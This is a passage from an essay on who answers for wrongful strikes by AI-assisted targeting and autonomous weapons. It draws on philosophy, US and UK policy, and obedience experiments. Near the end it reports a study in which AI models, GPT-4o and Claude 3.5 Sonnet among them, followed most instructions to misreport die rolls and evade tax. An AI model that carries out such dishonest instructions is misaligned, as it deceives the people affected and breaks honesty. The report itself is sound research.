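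Michael Robillard, another philosopher, goes further and denies that the machine makes a choice of its own. He concludes in a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017), that there are "no killer robots, just us". If he is right, no machine's choice comes between the humans and the killing. But "us" may mean several hundred engineers, officials and officers, which brings back the problem of many hands.

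### Shared responsibility and new rules

Sparrow considers each party's responsibility separately. He excuses programmers who disclosed the weapon's limits, because the people who deploy it have accepted the risk, and then excuses the commander because the machine made the choice. Miller considers the parties together, and holds politicians and commanders responsible for the harm if they knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable and used it anyway. In Miller's account, designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

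Miller's idea of joint responsibility answers the assumption that there is nobody else to hold responsible. It assigns responsibility to the members of a group, unlike Pettit's view that only the group is to blame. It doesn't by itself settle how much each member bears, and Bovens's paradox of sharing suggests that each will feel they bear very little. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke uses the military chain of command to settle this, since armies already use it to divide up responsibility.

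Other writers expect the law and ordinary practice to adapt. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses legal scholar Neha Jain's review of existing doctrines that could fill the gap. Many legal systems have long required the keeper of a tiger to pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the keeper was. Matthias himself noted that societies spread the cost of accidents that are no one's fault through taxes and insurance. Taddeo and Blanchard suggest that people could agree in advance to take responsibility for what a weapon does.

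These arrangements work best for compensation. A state can pay the families of the dead without anyone first proving that an officer did wrong. The arrangements are less useful for assigning blame, because if it is unfair to punish officers for something they couldn't control, a law permitting the punishment does not make it fairer.

### The gap in a perfectly run organization

Some of these disagreements come from mixing up different cases. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the debate over lethal autonomous weapons systems, separates easy cases from hard ones. If an engineer programs a weapon to attack civilians, the case is easy because the engineer is responsible. In a hard case, the weapon causes harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. Oimann also thinks that some authors confuse the responsibility gap with the problem of many hands.

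One way to separate the two views is to imagine a person who designs, builds, tests and launches a weapon alone, with no other offices to rely on or colleagues to blame. If the weapon bombs surrendering soldiers and its inventor is not responsible, the machine must be the reason. On the organizational view, the inventor is responsible. The example of the three offices that each trusted the others and bombed a class of children also supports this view, because it doesn't require an autonomous machine.

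The inventor may have known that the weapon could do this and taken the risk anyway. Or the inventor may have tested it thoroughly and had no reason to expect the attack. In that case the attack looks like an unforeseeable accident, which Sparrow tolerates. This leaves little room for a gap in which nobody is responsible.

A mismatch remains between the killing and anyone's guilt for it. A pilot who deliberately bombed the same soldiers would be a murderer, but the inventor is at worst reckless, so nobody is guilty of the murder. Even a perfectly run army would have this problem. It matters most to people who think someone should be punished as a murderer for such a killing, and less to those who mainly want the army to stop using the weapon.

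Adam Mickiewicz University describes an article that criticizes philosophers for paying too little attention to how militaries actually assign responsibility and to the incentives commanders face. If nobody answers for a strike by an autonomous weapon, that may be because superiors had reasons not to investigate thoroughly. An inquiry could show that the machine created the responsibility gap only if it had full access to the records and found that everyone involved had been careful.

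### When the software only recommends

Most of the AI described so far in American targeting proposes targets that a human then approves. The argument seems not to apply to these systems, because a person makes the decision. Sparrow agreed that human approval would avoid the dilemma "in the short-to-medium term", but he doubted that it would last, because fighting gets faster, enemies jam the links between weapons and their operators, and an army that requires human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

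He also thought that a version of the problem remains even when a human gives approval. A fighter pilot may see other aircraft only as icons that a computer has marked as friend or foe. If an icon is wrong and the pilot fires, it is unclear whether the pilot is to blame. Matthias had a related worry about machines that diagnose lung cancer. If an expert were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the machine. He thought supervision was impossible when a machine had more information than its supervisor or worked too fast to follow, and too expensive in other cases.

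These obstacles don't all support the view that the machine creates the gap. The pilot has seconds to act and no other source of information, but an officer who reviews a building on a target list could ask for a recent photograph. If there is no time to ask, that is usually because someone decided how fast the reviews should go. Human Rights Watch's June briefing, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), argues that a force can't create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse. The briefing cites reporting by +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system that generated tens of thousands of names of suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, often checking only that the target was male, although they knew the system made mistakes. A reviewer in that position has little control, but people set the pace and accepted the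 error rate, and an investigator could in principle identify them.

The same briefing calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions and warns of an "accountability gap". It doesn't cover autonomous weapons, so this gap doesn't depend on a machine making the final choice. Human Rights Watch attributes the gap to the opaque design of the systems, and to armed forces licensing them in secret with too little scrutiny. Secrecy and weak scrutiny are faults of organizations, but opacity is closer to what worried Matthias. It is hardest to deal with when the software draws on more material than any person could read. Suppose it infers from a million intercepted messages that a man is an enemy commander. The officer who approves the strike couldn't redo that work even in a week. The officer can still refuse, but refusing every recommendation like this would make the software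 useless.

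## The view that commanders remain responsible and approval procedures work

The American and British governments hold that responsibility for a strike depends largely on which officer approved the target, even if only software could have found it. People who take this view claim that responsibility stays with the chain of command whatever tools it uses, so if nobody answers for a wrongful strike, someone chose not to enforce the rules. They also claim that layers of approval protect civilians, and that people who followed the procedure and made an honest mistake don't deserve punishment. The two claims are compatible only if answering for a strike can mean something milder than punishment.

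### Responsibility follows authority

The Department of Defense set out the American position in a 2017 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons. Machines are not persons under the law, so only states and people can break it. States are responsible for how their armed forces use autonomous weapons, and individuals are responsible for their own decisions to use them. A person's responsibility depends on their role. For example, the commander in charge of an attack decides whether it is feasible to warn civilians first. People who do wrong while developing or testing a weapon could also face consequences, at least under domestic law.

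In a 2025 submission to the UN, the United States applied the same principle to military AI in general, including decision-support software, saying that states and individuals "remain legally responsible" for how they use it. It dismissed "meaningful human control" as a political slogan. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that at talks in Geneva in March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control, while American delegates proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The word "care" allows criticism of an officer who too readily believed a false file, but the phrase sets no minimum amount of checking.

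At UN talks in 2023, the United Kingdom said that accountability lies with the trained operators who use a system, commanders at every level and the specialists who advise them. That covers nearly everyone who approves a strike, but it doesn't establish how much responsibility each of them bears.

Britain also maintains that there is "no gap in the application of IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the law of war). The statement appears in *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, a training tool made with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. The claim is about which weapons the law covers, so it could be true even if no one enforced the law.

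The same tool uses the philosopher Deane Baker's comparison of an autonomous weapon to a dog. If a dog bites someone, its owner or handler has to answer for it, even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. The tool adds a case in which you look after a neighbour's dog and it attacks a postman. You are accountable because you were in charge of the dog. The neighbour is also accountable if they never mentioned that it hates postmen. This is more realistic than a rule that always blames the handler, but it requires someone to find out what the neighbour knew and what they told you. With a targeting system, several companies and a testing office may be in the neighbour's position.

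Lukas Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter, that any accountability gap comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". The chapter gives Filler's personal views, not US policy. Filler's example is a navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship collides with another through negligence. The Navy still relieves her of command, because a captain has to build a crew that acts responsibly without her. Filler thinks a commander who hands work to software is in the same position.

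Relieving a captain doesn't require proof that she was personally to blame, so a navy can do it even when many people contributed to a collision. Thompson's objection to blaming the official at the top is weaker when the penalty is losing a post rather than going to prison.

Filler agrees with Arendt that people in large organizations stop feeling responsible, and expects AI to make this worse. Software can work as a "moral car wash", in which a decision to strike passes through computations, confidence scores and procedural checks until the leader feels that the strike was technically authorized and not a personal choice. But Filler thinks the leader is still just as responsible.

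Filler is also stricter about ignorance than the American government. The Department of Defense holds that commanders must be judged on the information available to them at the time, and that it matters whether they acted in good faith. Filler argues that commanders who can't explain when a system is reliable have not earned the authority to use it. A commander who never asks how old the records behind a target are may have a defence under the Department's standard if nothing in the file suggested a problem. Under Filler's, the commander has failed by not asking.

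### A critic who also blames people

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Rebecca Crootof (2026) agrees with officials that people are responsible for what AI does in war, but uses this point to criticize those officials. Writing after the strike on the Iranian school, she argues that the Pentagon's process for choosing targets was deeply flawed, and that this mattered more than whether it had used AI. No investigation had finished when she wrote, so her account of what went wrong in that strike was partly inference.

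In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and then hired about 166 people to carry it out. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan, and that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon scrapped the policies, eliminated the posts and closed the offices. If those staff would have caught an error that later killed people, the officials who removed them bear some responsibility, even though they never saw the target file.

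Crootof doesn't think better enforcement would be enough. She accepts that courts shouldn't convict people of war crimes if no one acted wilfully, but this leaves a "legal loophole for accidents". Neither international nor domestic law gives victims a remedy for accidental harm, so armed forces have little legal incentive to prevent it. She has long argued for a way to compensate victims. The Department of Defense also holds that accidents and malfunctions don't violate the law of war, even when they kill civilians, but it doesn't treat this as a defect.

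One of her examples shows how hard it is to blame the right person. A confusing navigation interface led to the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, in which ten sailors died. The Navy removed the ship's captain, as Filler's principle requires, but Elish might call the captain a moral crumple zone, because someone else had designed the interface.

### Approval as a safeguard

Part of the case for approval procedures is that several reviewers together miss fewer errors than one. If three reviewers each miss one error in five, and they miss errors independently, only one error in 125 gets past all three. The benefit is smaller when reviewers consult the same out-of-date database, because they then tend to miss the same errors.

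The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, gives another reason to value early approvals. Soldiers in combat are often tired, frightened and short of time, so they rely on instinct. People who program a weapon and choose its targets beforehand can reason slowly and gather more information. Heller therefore prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification" before a mission to human control during it. His argument supports only unhurried approval, so it offers little support for an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name.

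Even careful approval lets some errors through. *Just War and Robots' Killings*, by the philosophers Simpson and Müller (2015), argues that some of these errors may be nobody's fault. Its central idea is a tolerance level, which is how reliable a system ought to be, given its cost, its value and who bears the risk if it fails.

They begin with the example of a bridge that regulators have approved for vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge falls after a once-in-300-years rainstorm, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because building a bridge strong enough to survive would have taken money better spent elsewhere.

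Some products can't be judged unreliable from a single failure. Suppose regulators accept that one patient in 1,000 will hallucinate after taking the malaria drug mefloquine. One patient's hallucinations don't show whether the actual rate is higher, so someone has to count the cases. The company may owe the patient compensation, but it isn't to blame for selling a drug that is valuable overall.

Simpson and Müller propose that public authorities set the tolerance level for autonomous weapons, engineers build weapons that meet it, and commanders stay within the approved uses. Anyone who fails to do their part is to blame for the resulting deaths. But if the level permits a weapon that attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants, and everyone has done their part, nobody is to blame for those civilians' deaths.

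One objection is that the civilians never agreed to this risk and gain nothing from it. Simpson and Müller reply that the alternative is a war fought by humans, which also endangers civilians. If a council builds a dam above a village, the villagers face a new risk that the dam will burst, but they are better off if it prevents more deaths than it causes. Simpson and Müller therefore require that the weapons put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows.

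The weapons also remove the risk to one side's soldiers while only reducing it for the other side's civilians. To show why this can be fair, Simpson and Müller imagine 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 are expected to die. One policy cuts the expected deaths to 11, but only by making a million people less safe. Another removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, which leaves 10 expected deaths. The second policy benefits some people more than others but makes everyone safer, and Simpson and Müller think the weapons could do the same.

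Simpson and Müller's argument excuses less than it may seem to. An out-of-date target file is a familiar fault, more like poor workmanship than a rare disaster. The excuse also requires someone to set a tolerance level and count the errors. Directive 3000.09 does not quantify acceptable risk, and the foreign civilians who bear the risk have no say in how much is acceptable. Simpson and Müller would blame public authorities that fail to regulate the weapons properly.

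### Why safety experts avoid punishing mistakes

A more practical reason not to punish honest mistakes, according to safety experts, is that people hide them if they expect punishment. The usual example is aviation, where NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and other aviation workers since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

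The psychologist James Reason helped popularize this approach under the name "just culture". People can safely report slips, but they still face punishment for recklessness. One test is whether a competent colleague in the same position would probably have made the same mistake. If so, punishing the individual does little good, because a replacement would probably make it too. Thompson rejected this reasoning as an excuse, but he too would look at the people who designed an office's procedures if every reviewer there would have made the same mistake.

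A targeting analyst who realizes they have mislabelled a building might be more willing to report the mistake before anyone bombs the building if they expect leniency. The case for leniency is weaker once people have died. The American aviation scheme doesn't waive penalties for accidents or crimes, so it mainly protects people who report violations that did no serious harm. NASA also publishes reports with the names removed, so other pilots can learn from them. If an armed force declines to punish an error and keeps the report secret, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned anything.

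### Comparing machines with soldiers

Heller argues that responsibility gaps count against autonomous weapons only if they are larger than the gaps that already exist. People who think these weapons create a responsibility gap usually compare them with a soldier who could stand trial, but Heller objects that soldiers often escape responsibility too. Suppose a soldier destroys a Red Cross ambulance, honestly believing that it is a tank. According to Heller, this is not a war crime even if the belief was grossly negligent, because the soldier lacked the necessary criminal intent. If an autonomous weapon makes the same mistake and nobody is convicted, the outcome is no worse.

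Heller also thinks that involving more people can make it easier to find someone responsible. Suppose a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills police officers. The officer who activated it may not have known about this weakness, but the programmer who tested it may have. In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, Müller likewise expects the weapons to make it easier to hold humans accountable for war crimes. But extra people help only if one of them knew about the problem, and nobody did in the case of the three offices that trusted one another. Heller's comparison is also awkward for officials who say there is no gap, because it assumes that a large one already exists.

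The international lawyer Marta Bo rejects the comparison between humans and autonomous weapons in her 2025 reply, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. Armed forces mostly use AI together with people. Engineers' assumptions shape what the software recommends, and the recommendations shape what officers decide, so an error often comes from the whole system. Some are "forced errors", final mistakes by a person that earlier faults made inevitable. One example could be the shot fired by Sparrow's fighter pilot at an aircraft that a computer has wrongly marked as an enemy.

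Bo also points out that there is no agreement on how many errors are acceptable, and that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. The lack of statistics is a problem for Simpson and Müller too, because nobody can show that a weapon is safer than soldiers without knowing how often soldiers make these errors.

Bo accepts that a gap already exists, but not that it is inevitable. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how a strike can kill civilians while everyone involved feels blameless. The specialist who estimated the casualties may feel the commander forced an unrealistic figure, the commander may believe the information was good, and everyone can blame the intelligence. Bo wants the law to take account of errors that build up across a system and expects it to focus more on failures to supervise.

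In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) answers that only evidence can settle whether software improves human decisions. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, does harm only when the output is wrong. When the output is right, the danger is that people will ignore it. He would keep humans involved only where we can't trust the machine. He doesn't address Bo's argument about accountability.

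His advice is hard to follow when software is right most of the time, because a reviewer can't tell in advance which recommendations are wrong. Error rates can also be misleading if AI lets a force attack more targets. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes without AI and gets four wrong, then carries out 1,000 with AI and gets 20 wrong. Its error rate has halved, but the number of wrongful strikes has increased fivefold.

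### Where the three views disagree

Four questions separate people who blame organizations, people who blame the machine and people who defend the chain of command:

- Does hierarchy change how people behave? Bauman, Kelman and Hamilton would expect people to take less care once a superior has authorized an act. Defenders of command expect clear duties to make people more careful. If the machine is the real problem, hierarchy should matter much less than whether a human chose the target.
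- Do extra layers of approval catch errors? If they do, an army that removes them to save time is choosing to accept more mistakes. If each office merely trusts the previous one, more signatures add little protection and make it harder to find anyone responsible.
- Do records and secrecy expose failures or hide them? Heller and Filler expect digital logs to help investigators trace decisions. If full records usually identify someone who was careless, then someone was responsible all along. If they show that everyone took proper care, the gap is real.
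- Can the law reach anyone? If prosecutors could bring charges but don't, the lack of a culprit is a choice, as Filler argues. If no law covers the mistake, enforcing the existing rules more strictly won't help, and legislators would have to change them.

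## Do people in a chain of command act as if less responsible?

Since the 1960s psychologists have tested how authority changes the way people treat others, often by having one volunteer give another electric shocks. The results support part of what Bauman, Kelman and Hamilton expected. People who only pass on an order feel less responsible for the pain than people who decide to inflict it, and they seem more willing to obey. But many people refused. The experiments also deal mainly with harm that people know they are causing, whereas an officer who approves a strike on the wrong building usually doesn't know it is the wrong one.

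### Milgram's experiments

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, told volunteers that they were helping with a study of memory. Each volunteer read word pairs to a "learner" in another room, who was really an actor. Whenever the learner made a mistake, the volunteer had to press the next of 30 switches on a machine that seemed to deliver shocks rising from 15 to 450 volts, but actually gave the learner none. If a volunteer hesitated, an experimenter told them to continue but made no threats.

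In the first published version, the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and soon fell silent. Milgram (1963) reported that 26 of 40 men continued to the maximum voltage. A group of psychiatrists had predicted that about one person in a thousand would go that far (Blass, 1999, *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*).

Milgram later ran more than 20 variations, and a few of them resemble a bureaucracy. In one, the subject only read out the memory test while another apparent volunteer pressed the switches. Of the 40 subjects, 37 (92.5%) stayed to the end, the highest rate in Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions* apart from a pilot study in which the learner made no sound. An analyst who labels a building or a specialist who estimates the casualties is in much the same position, because the strike depends on their work but somebody else fires the missile.

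Milgram's subjects obeyed less when the authority was farther away. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth obeyed to the end. *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram's 1974 book, describes how some subjects told the experimenter they were raising the voltage while they repeatedly pressed the lowest switch. A commander who directs a strike from another continent might therefore get less obedience than the reports suggest. But soldiers have a stronger reason to obey than Milgram's subjects did, because they can go to prison for ignoring a lawful order.

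Other people's behaviour also mattered. When two fellow "teachers", both actors, refused to continue, 36 of 40 subjects stopped before the end as well.

Across Milgram's variations, full obedience ranged from zero to 92.5% and averaged 43%, so most of his subjects disobeyed, as Social Science Space's *Research Ethics* (2014) points out. *Meta-Milgram*, which pooled 21 of the variations and 740 subjects, found almost the same average. It also found that people obeyed more when they caused the harm indirectly and less when the authority was far away. The average means little by itself, because it depends on which variations Milgram chose to run. The range is more useful for an army, because it suggests that the same kind of people will mostly comply or mostly refuse depending on how their work is arranged.

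Milgram explained his results by what he called the agentic state, in which a person who accepts an authority comes to see himself as the instrument of someone else's wishes and stops feeling responsible for what he does. His data fit this only partly. After the experiment, he asked subjects to divide the responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. People who had disobeyed gave themselves the largest share. People who had obeyed to the end gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves, according to Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*.

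Grzyb and Dolinski still think the agentic state is real. They argue that subjects who had just finished shocking a stranger had begun to blame themselves, and may have felt quite differently while pressing the switches. That is possible, but it makes Milgram's explanation harder to test. It also means that an inquiry that asks an officer, months after a strike, how responsible they feel will learn little about their state of mind when they approved it.

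### What the subjects thought they were doing

Another objection is that many subjects saw through the experiment. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, the psychologist Gina Perry and her colleagues analyse an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, who compared the shocks subjects gave with how far they believed the shocks were real. In 18 of 23 variations, subjects who fully believed that they were hurting the learner gave weaker shocks on average than subjects who had doubts. In an earlier study of 91 conversations recorded just after the experiments, most obedient subjects said they had gone on because they thought the learner wasn't really being harmed. Perry concludes that subjects obeyed because of commonsense judgments about the situation, and less automatically than Milgram claimed, according to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley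 Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019).

Participants who continued to 450 volts despite the man's screams had a strong motive to say afterwards that they hadn't believed the shocks were real. Murata's comparison therefore can't show whether doubt led people to obey or obedience led them to report doubts, though both probably happened.

Even if Perry is right, we may still learn something about targeting from the experiments. In a book review that Blass quotes, V. Lee Hamilton, who wrote *Crimes of Obedience* with Kelman, argued that Milgram's subjects were less like soldiers ordered to shoot civilians than like employees who make a dangerous product and assume that their company would never endanger its customers. A reviewer in an approval chain can easily make the same assumption. If the file lists the building as an arms depot and three offices have already signed it,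 the reviewer has good reason to think that no child will be hurt. On Perry's account, the way to make such people more careful is to give them better evidence of the harm, such as a photograph of the building taken last week.

The social psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue in *Working Toward the Experimenter* that Milgram's subjects identified with the experimenter and his science. In their account, subjects gave the shocks because they believed they were contributing to something worthwhile, not because they had handed over responsibility and were passively following orders. Psychologists call this engaged followership. One piece of evidence is how subjects responded to the phrases the experimenter used to urge them on when they hesitated. The first three, which were more like requests, usually worked. The last one told subjects they had no choice, and it always led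 them to refuse.

Grzyb and Dolinski find the case for engaged followership weak. They note that the last phrase also contradicted the experimenter's promise at the start that subjects could leave whenever they liked. In a more recent experiment, people obeyed just as often when they thought they were helping with a marketing test as when they thought they were helping science. Grzyb and Dolinski also discuss the possibility that people obey simply because they dread a confrontation. An average of about 11% went to the end in the variations where a subject could stop without defying the experimenter to his face, compared with about 55% where stopping required a confrontation.

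These explanations would lead an army to different remedies. If staff approve bad strikes because they fear arguing with the colonel, it would help to let them record an objection on a form or raise it with someone outside the unit. But if they approve strikes because they believe in the campaign, they may never want to object, and a form would change little. What leaders say about the war's purpose and about how many targets they hope to hit would then matter more than any particular order.

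### Passing on an order

In a 1974 Australian study, Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann split the role of Milgram's teacher between a "transmitter", who passed on the order to give a shock, and an "executant", who pressed the switch. Among 50 executants, 28% went to the maximum shock (40% of the men and 16% of the women), the lowest rate Blass found for any standard version of the experiment. The transmitters obeyed more often. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) reviews such work and also concludes that intermediaries are more obedient than people who do the harm themselves.

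Being in charge doesn't necessarily make people more careful either. In an unpublished 1982 study that Blass describes, Gloria Shelton's subjects read a detailed summary of Milgram's experiment and answered questions about it. She then put each of them in charge of a similar session. They knew the learner was an actor, but not that the teacher was too. As the voltage rose, the teacher cursed, complained of stomach pains, came close to tears and begged to stop. Despite what they had read, 22 of the 24 subjects ordered the teacher to continue to the end.

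Emilie Caspar, a neuroscientist at Ghent University, avoided the problem of disbelief by using real shocks. She and her colleagues recruited volunteers in pairs and gave one person in each pair mildly painful shocks to the hand. The other person watched the hand twitch on a screen and earned five euro cents for each shock. Sometimes this person was a commander, who freely decided whether to order a shock, and sometimes an intermediary, who passed on an order from the experimenter. A third party then pressed the button. Intermediaries always gave the order to a human, but commanders sometimes gave it to a simple robot.

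Caspar's team ran the experiment twice, with 40 people and then with 48. After each round they asked participants how responsible they felt for the outcome, on a scale from "not responsible at all" to "fully responsible". The average ratings were:

| | Intermediary | Commander of a human | Commander of a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 56% | 81% | 82% |
| Second experiment | 56% | 76% | 86% |

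The intermediaries felt less responsible than the commanders, as the organizational view predicts. But they still rated their responsibility above the middle of the scale, even though the experimenter had made the decision and another person had pressed the button. Bovens's paradox of sharing therefore holds only in part, since the intermediaries did not act as though there were a fixed amount of responsibility to divide up.

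Replacing the human at the end of the chain with a machine did not make commanders feel less responsible. In the second experiment it made them feel more responsible, perhaps because there was nobody else to share the responsibility with. This is some evidence against the idea that machines weaken people's sense of responsibility. But it doesn't bear on Sparrow's argument, because the robot only pressed the button it was told to press.

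### Measuring the feeling of authorship

People asked how responsible they feel may give whatever answer makes them look good. Caspar and other researchers therefore also measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its effects, in a way that is harder to fake.

The participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. In the second experiment with commanders and intermediaries, the tone came 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after the final button press. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when, for instance, a magnetic pulse to the brain made their finger move. Researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. They often also record the brain's electrical response about a tenth of a second after the tone. They take a weaker response to mean that the participant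 is attending less to the result of the action.

In 2016 Caspar and her colleagues used both measures on civilians who could shock another volunteer for money. When the experimenter told them what to do, they judged the delay to be longer and their brains responded less to the tone than when they chose for themselves. A later experiment added a commander and found a reduced sense of agency both in people who took orders and in people who gave them, so the feeling of authorship did not simply move from the subordinate to the superior (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard 2018, *Only giving orders?*). Participants also chose to give more shocks as commanders than when they had to press the button themselves.

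Soldiers may react differently because following orders is part of their job. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) compared 38 junior officer cadets with 39 civilian students. The civilians had a weaker sense of agency under orders, as before. Orders made no difference to the cadets' time estimates, but their sense of agency was already low when they were free to choose. It also made no difference whether the orders came from a military officer or a civilian.

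The researchers then tested 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. The privates and junior cadets again showed little sense of agency, even when they chose freely. The senior cadets, like civilians, had a stronger sense of agency when they chose for themselves. Caspar and her colleagues suggest that officer training, which teaches people to answer for their decisions, may restore the sense of agency that people lose in a strict hierarchy. They checked whether the senior cadets differed only because less suitable cadets had dropped out, but the junior cadets who later left had a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed.

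This result gives defenders of the chain of command only weak support. The study compared different people and didn't follow the same people through training. The difference between senior and junior cadets when they chose freely was small enough to be due to chance. The two measures also disagreed for junior cadets, whose brains responded less to the tone under orders but whose time estimates didn't change. Even senior cadets lost some of their sense of agency when they followed orders, as measured by their time estimates. Most people in an approval chain work at someone else's direction, so training that strengthens the sense of agency only in free choices would mainly help the commander.

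The experiments with commanders and intermediaries raise a more basic doubt about whether time estimates measure responsibility. The intermediaries rated themselves 20 to 30 points less responsible than the commanders, but their time estimates were no different. The estimates therefore don't measure how responsible people feel, and they are even less a measure of how responsible people are.

Caspar's team also scanned participants' brains while they watched the hand twitch. Areas that respond to other people's pain became active about equally in commanders and intermediaries, but some responses were weaker than in an earlier experiment where people pressed the button themselves. This fits Bauman's claim that distance dulls the reaction to suffering, and suggests that it dulls commanders' reactions no less than those of the people who relay their orders. But only 23 people's scans were usable,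 too few to rule out modest differences, and the earlier experiment used different volunteers. Brain areas that respond to pain also do other things, so their activity is an uncertain guide to how much someone cares.

### Handing the task to a machine

People may also behave worse when they delegate a task to software. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported the results, and they earned more for reporting higher numbers. When they reported the results themselves, about 95% were honest.

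Others had a machine report for them. Of those who had to write explicit rules, such as "when the die shows 2, report 6", about 75% stayed honest. Of those who chose a set of examples for the machine to learn from, about half did. Of those who only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. The pattern was almost the same in a first study of 597 people, who were assigned a method, and a second of 801, who could also decline to delegate. Köbis and his colleagues think the vaguer methods let people benefit from cheating without having to tell the machine to cheat.

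Commanders can set goals for targeting software in a similar way. Someone who would never write "accept buildings that we haven't checked this year" might still ask for a system that produces 100 targets a day and leave others to find out what that requires. The comparison is limited because the participants were cheating for a few cents and nobody got hurt. An officer who asks for many targets may also sincerely want all of them to be genuine.

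The researchers then had people write instructions in ordinary language, either for another person or for an AI model. In the die game, people didn't request more cheating from machines than from humans. But human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models followed about 95% of them in the die game and about 60% in a similar tax-evasion game. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' cheating most, and general reminders about honesty had less effect on most of the models. The four models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more or less often.

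Neither effect is unique to machines. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites findings by economists that people who can pick a human agent to share out money for them tend to pick the one who gives away the least. In the paper's own experiment, however, people who handed their decisions to artificial agents cooperated more in a game where the whole group loses if too few contribute. Delegation seems to free people from the discomfort of acting selfishly in the moment, but it can also commit them to a sensible plan. Which happens probably depends on what they have to specify in advance and what they stand to gain.

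Software can give advice as well as take instructions. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI advisers in military decisions, cites laboratory work in which people obeyed robots in positions of authority about as much as they obeyed humans. It also criticizes most earlier experiments for using brief encounters and forcing people to choose between two extreme options. A real commander who doubts a recommendation can usually wait, ask for another drone pass or choose a smaller bomb.

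### Refusal as a safeguard

Arendt worried that robot soldiers would free a despot from needing other people's support. The experiments give some basis for this worry, because they show how often ordinary people withhold that support. In each of Caspar's two experiments with intermediaries, ten people deliberately refused to pass on at least some of the orders to give a shock. Most of the human agents in the die game wouldn't cheat for their principals. An approval chain contains many people who could refuse, and replacing any of them with software leaves fewer who could, unless its makers have built the software to refuse too.

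Refusal is much more effective when it comes from someone with equal authority. In one of Milgram's variations, two experimenters of equal rank ran the session. At 150 volts, when the learner demanded to be let out, one experimenter ordered the subject to continue and the other ordered him to stop. Of 20 subjects, 18 stopped at exactly that point, one had already stopped, and one stopped a step later. Nothing the learner said or did in other variations had such a sharp effect. This suggests that a lawyer or civilian-harm officer who can order a stop with the same authority as the commander would protect people better than one who can only advise, like the lawyers in an American approval chain.

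A lone subordinate has less influence. Milgram observed that an army can easily replace one soldier who refuses, and that the danger is that others will follow. When two teachers rebelled in his experiment, others did follow. But when Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009 and had one actor refuse, obedience didn't fall significantly, as the psychologist Arthur Miller notes in *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram" (Burger, 2009)*. The results could differ because of the number of people who refused, Burger's shorter procedure or chance.

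People also need time to think before they refuse. An article in The Psychologist lists four features of Milgram's set-up that made it hard to refuse: the shocks rose in small steps, responsibility was diffuse or missing, the situation was new to the subjects, and they had little time to think. Targeting staff are used to their work, but if they have to handle a target every few minutes, they may have less time to think than Milgram's subjects did.

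A more serious limit is that people can refuse only what they recognize as wrong. Milgram's subjects heard the learner scream, and the agents in the die game knew they were being instructed to lie. The three offices that approved a strike on a reopened community centre saw no reason to refuse, because each believed the file. Willingness to disobey is a good safeguard against commanders who order atrocities, but it does little to prevent mistakes caused by an out-of-date database.

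### Testing it on a targeting staff

These experiments counted shocks, lies and refusals. They did not measure whether people in a chain of command check less carefully, which matters most for mistaken strikes. A person who feels only half responsible for a strike might not look for a recent photograph, or might look for one anyway out of professional pride.

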